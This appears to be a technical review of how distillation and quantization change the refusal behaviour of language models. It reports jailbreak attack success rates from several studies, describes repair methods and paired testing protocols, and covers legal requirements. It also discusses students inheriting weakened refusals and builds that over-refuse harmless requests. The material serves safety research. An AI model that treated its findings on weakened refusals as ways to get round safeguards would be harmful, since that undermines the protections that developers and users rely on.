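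Distillation in the chat format rotated the refusal direction by 41 to 58 degrees, much more than quantization did in Kadadekar's builds. Distillation on plain text rotated it by at most 14 degrees, but the attack success rate on HarmBench still more than doubled for the Llama student trained this way.

Student models trained on plain text followed ordinary instructions less well. Mixing the two formats equally was a partial compromise for Gemma. It kept over 90% of the improvement in instruction following, and the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 38.9% instead of 51.4%.

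### Safe answers that make students less safe

Training a student model on its teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They trained three students on these replies and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts.

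| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated training runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance. Updating all the weights instead of a small added set made little difference for Gemma, which still gave unsafe replies to 19.8% of prompts.

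About a third of o1-mini's replies were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary cases. These are safe but detailed answers on sensitive matters, such as a careful account of a controversial event or a partly declined role-play. A student may learn from them to engage with such requests without learning where the teacher stops. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training. The refusal-only data set was smaller, so less training may explain some of the reduction in harm, but it doesn't explain why two students improved. A student trained only on simple refusals might also decline more harmless questions, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure. All three students also became worse at school mathematics, with or without the boundary cases.

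Some of the apparent loss of safety came from greater fluency. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen3-8B's replies in Swahili were nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards, that share was about 10 points lower, and the share of unsafe replies had risen by a similar amount. A small model can therefore have a low rate of harmful replies because it doesn't understand the language.

### Distilled reasoning models

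A student model can copy more from reasoning text than from a short refusal. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students could still give harmful replies after training on safe responses from R1. It traced this to flaws in the reasoning in those responses, where R1 sometimes failed to recognise a harmful request, wavered over it or included dangerous details before refusing.

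*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models and found that distilling reasoning into a model generally made it less safe. In the worst case, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation, on prompts with added text that encouraged compliance. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, however, resisted such prompts better after distillation.

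The measure may exaggerate the losses, because it counts a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is harmful. A starting model that answers directly has no reasoning to judge, so it can be marked unsafe only for its answer. On one set of prompts, 11.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers in reasoning mode were unsafe, but 15.6% of its replies were unsafe when the reasoning was also counted.

In other audits, the loss ranges from slight to very large. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), six students distilled from R1 identified risky content correctly 74.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for their starting models. Further safety training raised the students' rate to 83.1%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports safety scores of 80% for ordinary chat models and 20% for distilled reasoning models on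 a set of adversarial prompts.

The chat models in that audit may not always be the right models to compare the students with. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek made some of its students from base models, which have had no chat training. Such a student may never have had the chat version's safety training, so a safety gap between them wouldn't show that distillation removed it.

### Teachers that make students safer

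Distillation can also improve safety if the teacher corrects the student's own mistakes. In the usual "off-policy" method, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher always starts with a refusal, the student gets no practice in recovering after it has started to comply. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token. The loss for a reply is

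$$L = \sum_l \mathrm{KL}\big(p_l \,\big\|\, q_l\big)$$

where $p_l$ and $q_l$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position $l$. Suppose the student gives a harmful word 60% and a safe one 40%, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The loss at that position is 1.14. If the student lowers the harmful word to 10%, the loss falls to 0.02.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used this method with a teacher whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, the initial training on web text. The student was the same size, 1.7 billion parameters, but had ordinary pretraining. All versions also received the usual safety training. They measured attack success before and after training each model further on school mathematics, since even harmless training like this often weakens refusal.

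| Version | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student without a teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher, off-policy | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher, on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| The safety-pretrained teacher itself | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The student kept most of its safety only when it had both the special teacher and on-policy training. Before the mathematics training, the versions looked almost equally safe, so a test at that stage would have missed the difference. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of who writes the text, because the off-policy version also used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q_l\|p_l)$.

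The student also kept its general ability, with an average score of 48.2% compared with the teacher's 27.4%. The same small teacher also made larger Llama students safer, though by less. After mathematics training, the attack success rate was 11.6% instead of 18.7% for a 3-billion-parameter student, and 11.9% instead of 16.7% for one with 8 billion. The benefit for the 1.7-billion-parameter student disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful. Shang and colleagues leave quantization to future work, so it is unknown whether the safety benefit would survive in a 4-bit build for a phone.

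A student doesn't always copy its teacher's excessive refusals. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but students trained on-policy did not over-refuse. However, a student can also pick up its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) studies this effect with teachers whose refusals the researchers had deliberately weakened. Filtering harmful text out of the training data may therefore not be enough if the teacher is unsafe.

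The most capable teacher is not necessarily the best one. *EASE* (2025) taught safety reasoning to a 1.5-billion-parameter student and found that a teacher below a certain level of ability did harm, even after the researchers filtered out its harmful examples. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the safety gap between teacher and student did not simply follow the teacher's ability. The paper traces some of the student's unsafe replies to behaviour inherited from its base model, and filters them out by generating several replies and choosing among them. On a phone that needs 14 seconds per reply, generating four in sequence would take almost a minute.

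*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids an outside teacher because using one can restore safety at the expense of reasoning. The model writes its own safety examples, a guard model filters them, and the model trains on those that remain. The paper reports substantial safety gains with competitive reasoning for distilled R1 models and Qwen3.

A guard model can also be the teacher. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains a soft prompt, a short series of vectors fed to the chat model along with the user's text, without changing the model's weights. The soft prompt adds less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation, far less than running a separate guard. However, a user could remove the soft prompt as easily as a separate filter.

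### A detector for pedestrians and cyclists

In a perception study, Karjol and Hanna trained three object detectors on 70,000 driving images: a large one, a small one without a teacher, and an identical small one with the large detector as its teacher. Comparing them separates the teacher's effect from the effect of small size. The main score, mean average precision (mAP), combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

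| | Teacher, 43.7 million parameters | Small, no teacher, 11.2 million | Small, distilled, 11.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, full precision | 0.595 | 0.533 | 0.532 |
| mAP, 8 bits | 0.456 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Share of detections that are right, full precision | 71.8% | 63.3% | 71.6% |
| Share of detections that are right, 8 bits | 54.6% | 65.3% | 74.8% |
| mAP for pedestrians, full precision | 0.685 | 0.613 | 0.613 |
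| mAP for cyclists, full precision | 0.522 | 0.453 | 0.450 |

Quantizing to 8 bits reduced the distilled student's mAP by 5.6% and the teacher's by 23.4%. Karjol and Hanna conclude that distillation makes the student robust to quantization, but the small detector trained without a teacher lost only 5.8%, so the robustness came with the smaller network. Larger language models usually lose less from quantization than smaller ones, whereas here the larger network lost more. Karjol and Hanna attribute this to a wider spread of weights in large networks, although a problem in converting this one network could also explain it.

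Distillation did reduce false detections, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the correct labels full weight in the loss instead of half. The two small detectors have the same mAP, so the distilled one probably does worse at some other confidence thresholds. A developer should therefore compare them at the threshold the car will use.

Distillation did not help the student find more people. The student trailed the full-precision teacher by about 7 points on both pedestrians and cyclists. Averaged over all classes, all three detectors found about 42% of objects at 8 bits, while the full-precision teacher found 55%. For a car, missing a cyclist is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The quantized detectors have not yet run on automotive hardware.

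### Waymo's onboard students

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, trains large teacher models for driving, simulation and evaluation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The driving teacher is too big to make decisions in real time on a vehicle, so Waymo distills it into a smaller student that has a similar structure and runs in its cars. Waymo says the student retains the teacher's superior performance but gives no figures comparing the two.

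Waymo says it tests the student in difficult situations in a simulator and uses a program called the Critic to find poor driving in simulation and on the road. The company releases an improved driver only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. On the car, a separate validation layer checks every path the student proposes and enforces physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

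The validation layer resembles the monitor in a Simplex architecture, but it is AI-based, so engineers can't verify it as fully as the pendulum's simple index. The checks may also share the driver's weaknesses, because the simulator and Critic come from the same foundation model as the driver, and that model also produces signals for validating paths. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, which is good evidence that the whole system is safe. But the crash data can't show what the student lost in distillation, because the validation layer may catch some of the student's errors.

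### Separating size, data and objective

The table sorts the main results by comparison. A dash means that the study gives no such comparison.

| Study | Student compared with teacher | Compared with starting model | Compared with equal model without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Safer on one test, less safe on two | Less safe | – |
| Budathoki and colleagues, chat format | – | Less safe | Similar in four of six cases, less safe in two |
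| Zhang and colleagues, all replies | Less safe | Less safe in two of three | – |
| Li and colleagues | – | Generally less safe | – |
| Kini and colleagues | – | Much less safe, if the chat model was the starting point | – |
| Shang and colleagues, on-policy | Less safe after further training | – | Safer |
| Karjol and Hanna | Less accurate at full precision, more accurate at 8 bits | – | Fewer false detections, same mAP |

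Small size alone doesn't explain the loss of refusals. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with students of 12 to 14 billion parameters, and unsafe replies rose by 0.9 to 8.4 points. They rose less in Qwen3-14B than in Qwen3-8B, but more in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 3 8B, so the model family seems to matter at least as much as size. Li and colleagues also found no consistent link between size and safety across 32 models. Size has a clearer effect on perception, where both small detectors trailed the large one by the same amount at detecting pedestrians.

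The evidence that training data matters is stronger. Changing only the prompt format altered Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench by 32 points. Training made Qwen3-8B less safe when the data included the boundary cases, but safer when they were removed. The training objective also matters, but its effect depends on the teacher. On-policy training with an ordinary safety-trained teacher did no better than training without one, and it helped only when the teacher's safety behaviour was hard to remove.

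## Preserving safety in compression and testing the build that ships

The original model usually still refuses harmful requests, so it can serve as a teacher for its quantized build. *Q-resafe* uses the original this way to repair a build after quantization. Two other methods work during quantization. One adds a safety term to the error that quantization minimises, and the other leaves the weights that matter most for safety unrounded.

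### Patching a quantized model

The patch takes three steps:

1. The original and the quantized model answer the same prompts. The original's reply counts as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected, so nobody has to rate them.
2. A score marks the weights that matter most for safety. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, and the top 60% qualify. The program repeats this selection during training.
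3. Training adjusts only the selected weights, and the program rounds the correction to the build's own number format.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimises

$$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities from the patched and unpatched models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. If patching doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket is log 4, or 1.39. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

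*Q-resafe* tested the patch on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. For Llama, the attack success rate was 0.3% for the original model, 1.8% for the patched build, and 17 to 42% for builds made with three other 4-bit methods, which also trained on harmless conversations. For Gemma, the patched build's rate was within one percentage point of the original's 9.2%. The patch took 1.2 GPU hours, while DPO without selecting weights took 3.8 to 9.6 GPU hours for about the same safety.

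Some of the damage that the patch repaired probably came from training rather than rounding, since training on harmless data can weaken refusal by itself. AWQ involves no such training, so it better isolates the effect of rounding. Under one sampling setting, the success rate of attacks on Llama was 25.1% for the original model, 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ build and 25.0% after repair. (The paper elsewhere compares the 42.4% with the original's 0.3%, which comes from a different test.) But this version of the repair skipped training and kept the critical weights at 16 bits, which takes more memory.

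The memory cost of the trained patch is unclear. The paper lists the patched 4-bit files at 3.5 GB for both models, although the originals are 12.6 and 17.1 GB. A quarter of those sizes would be about 3.2 and 4.3 GB, so at least the figure for Gemma looks wrong. The patch should need no special hardware if the corrected weights really stay in the build's format.

### Adding safety to the quantization objective

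Most quantization methods try to keep a model's outputs close to the original's. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, added a second aim, which is to stay away from the base model, the version before chat and safety training:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{quant}}\big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{quant}}\big)$$

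The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probabilities. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.75.

The method adjusts rotations and scalings rather than retraining the weights. These adjustments cancel out in the unrounded model but spread large values more evenly, so rounding does less damage. The software merges them into the weights, which adds no delay on the device, according to Wee and colleagues. The method needs the base model and 128 passages of ordinary text, but no safety data. For Llama 2 7B it took 26 minutes on a data-centre GPU, compared with 22 without the safety term.

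The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, for three of the five models. Both quantized versions use 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations.

| Model | Original | Quantized without the safety term | With the safety term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The term recovered about half of Llama 3.1's loss, but this estimate is probably favourable because the researchers seem to have chosen $\alpha = 0.75$ using the same test. Other values gave 58.1 to 59.0%. Qwen2's gain of 0.3 points could be chance. A multiple-choice test also measures whether a model recognises the safe answer, not whether it refuses. Wee and colleagues did test Qwen2 on harmful requests, and their build resisted them best.

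A build that refuses more than the original chat model can also have a lower loss. Suppose every reply starts with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the chat model says "Sorry" 90% of the time while the base model says it 20% of the time. An exact copy of the chat model has a loss of −1.02, but a build that says "Sorry" 95% of the time has a lower loss, −1.41. The rotations and scalings limit how far a build can shift towards refusal, but a developer should still check its replies to harmless requests.

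### Keeping safety-critical weights at higher precision

Critical Weight Protection, from Al Hakim and colleagues, scores every weight before quantization. The safety part of the score is

$$S_{\text{safe}} = I_{\text{safe}} - \beta\, I_{\text{general}}$$

where $I$ is the average squared gradient of the loss, on harmful requests for the first term and ordinary instructions for the second. A high score means that a small change in the weight affects safety more than general ability. The researchers computed a similar score for stereotypes and added the two. Using 128 examples from each dataset, they kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

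The table shows the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

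The Llama results are too high to count as recovered safety. Protection leaves 60% of the weights unchanged, so it should bring the build's figure closer to the original's 15.2%, not raise it to 66.1%. The remaining rounding error may have pushed the model towards refusal, or something else in the set-up may have changed. Testing the build on harmless requests in Korean and Arabic would show whether it refuses those too often as well.

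The memory cost is high. Sixty per cent of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits average

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2 \text{ bits per weight}$$

An 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 11.2 GB, compared with 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. A phone that reads 85 GB a second could generate at most about 8 tokens a second with it, compared with 21 for the 4-bit build. An 8-bit build is smaller and faster than the 11.2 GB model, and none of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted refusal significantly after correction for multiple tests. Protecting only 20% of the weights would lower the average to 6.4 bits per weight. This worked about as well on two English safety tests with Llama, but general safety knowledge fell by 2.7 points.

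Protection also works poorly on many accelerators, because the 16-bit weights are scattered among the 4-bit ones. The device would need to store their positions and run special code to combine the two formats, and an integer-only accelerator could not use 16-bit floating-point weights at all. Giving whole layers or matrices more bits is easier but doesn't reliably help. In a build Kaya tested that mixed 4-bit and 6-bit weights, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies rose by 8.0 points, slightly more than with 4 bits throughout.

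### Would a repair work on another build?

Two builds made by the same method can behave differently. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the sample of text that GPTQ and AWQ use to choose their rounding. In five of eight combinations of model and test, this reversed which method scored higher. The tests measured ability, not refusal, but Kaya's random errors show that refusal can also vary by several points.

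None of the three repairs has been tested against this kind of variation. *Q-resafe* comes closest, because its patch also cut attack success from between 19% and 35% to 5 or 6% with three other quantization methods, but it did not test repeated builds by one method. Al Hakim and colleagues repeated some tests with three random seeds, which varied the replies but not the build. Wee and colleagues leave testing with other calibration data to future work.

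A better experiment would make perhaps ten builds from different calibration samples, repair each one, and compare all 20 versions with the original. It should also protect a random 60% of weights as a control, to show whether the choice of weights matters or only their number. Al Hakim and colleagues ran a similar control for stereotypes, protecting the weights most important for general ability instead. That build did worse than plain AWQ, so the choice of weights does seem to matter for stereotypes.

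The trained patch seems the most practical of the three for edge devices because it needs neither 4-bit activations nor scattered 16-bit weights. Any repair produces a new build, which needs its own test.

### A paired test for one build

A developer who has the original can test a build in six steps:

1. Fix the configuration that will ship: the model file, the software, the prompt format, the precision of the key-value cache and the sampling settings.
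2. Make an 8-bit build from the same original with the same conversion software, using a method that rounds only the weights.
3. Collect four sets of prompts in each supported language: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests (some of them worded like jailbreaks), and open-ended questions that leave room for stereotypes.
4. Give every prompt to the original, the 8-bit build and the build that will ship.
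5. Grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and count label changes in each direction.
6. Run the shipping build again on the target device, with the software that users will have.

The 8-bit build is the baseline for label changes, and the harmless requests test whether a build that looks safer is just refusing more often. Kadadekar's builds showed that a test of general quality can't replace these checks.

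People should check some of the automatic grades, for example all pairs with different labels and a random sample of the rest, as Kaya did. The test should also let replies finish, because cut-off replies are harder to grade.

The last step matters because the device may round activations or calculate differently. Kaya found no significant difference between two programs running the same original models on a computer, but a phone's accelerator may differ more. When the original won't fit on the phone, as is often the case, the developer can run the shipping build on both the workstation and the phone to separate the device's effect from that of rounding.

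### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a 5-point change and expects 15% of labels to flip. With a flip rate $d$ and a change $\delta$, Zhuang, Li and Fan's formula for paired tests gives

$$n \approx 2.8^2 \times \frac{d}{\delta^2} = 2.8^2 \times \frac{0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 470$$

With 470 prompts, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the change. In a typical test of that size, about 70 labels would flip, 47 from harmless to harmful and 23 from harmful to harmless. A 90% chance of detection requires about 630 prompts.

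These numbers apply to each set of prompts, so four sets need about 1,900 prompts in every language. Four tests at the 5% level have up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if their errors are independent. A stricter threshold for each test reduces this risk but raises the requirement to about 670 prompts per set. At 35 tokens a second, a phone would need about seven and a half hours to write 1,900 replies of 500 tokens, and longer if it overheats.

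To test whether a build is equivalent to its original, Singh recommends declaring the largest acceptable change in advance, then checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within it. Failing to find a change does not prove equivalence. If 35 of 470 labels flip in each direction, the interval is about ±2.9 points, so the build passes a 5-point limit. With 100 prompts and the same flip rate, the interval would be ±6.4 points and the test would be inconclusive.

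Singh's planning formula gives 371 prompts for this case. But the build has to pass two one-sided tests, one against a rise and one against a fall, and with that many prompts a build with no real change would pass both only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 514 prompts. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh examined had a limit set in advance.

### What laws and standards require

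The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43 when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. A provider who assessed the original and later ships a 4-bit build would therefore have to consider whether the system still complies. These duties do not yet apply, and most chat apps are not high-risk systems.

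The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under Recital 109, someone who modifies a model has duties only for the modification. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat that person as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Quantization after training uses a tiny fraction of that, so volunteers who publish quantized builds would normally stay below the threshold.

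California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial, which leaves them some discretion over whether quantization counts. The law applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{23}$, less than 1% of that threshold, so most models small enough for a phone fall outside the law.

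ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a safety specification for AI in systems installed in series-production road vehicles. A safety argument based on it therefore has to hold for the network in the car, including any effects of compression, not only for a full-precision version on a workstation.

### Naming the tested build

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version the developer tested, and that rules should require developers to name the deployed configuration. Naming it takes almost no effort, and it lets a buyer or regulator see at once if a developer tested a 16-bit model but shipped a 4-bit one.

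Precision alone doesn't identify a build, so a useful report would also name the quantization method, the software and the exact file, for example by its checksum (a short code computed from its contents). Testing and identifying the file itself also matters because someone can make a build misbehave even though the original model looks harmless.

Testing many builds takes much more work than naming the one that was tested. A volunteer who publishes 20 builds of one model would need to grade about 38,000 replies per language, plus 1,900 from the original. If this were required for every file, many volunteers would probably stop publishing or copy results from one build to another.

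A lighter rule could let publishers mark a build as untested and leave the full test to companies that put it in a product. Publishers could then test the most downloaded builds first. Sharing the original model's label for each prompt would let others who use the same prompts and grader skip retesting the original. Kaya released such labels but withheld the replies to harmful prompts to avoid spreading harmful instructions.
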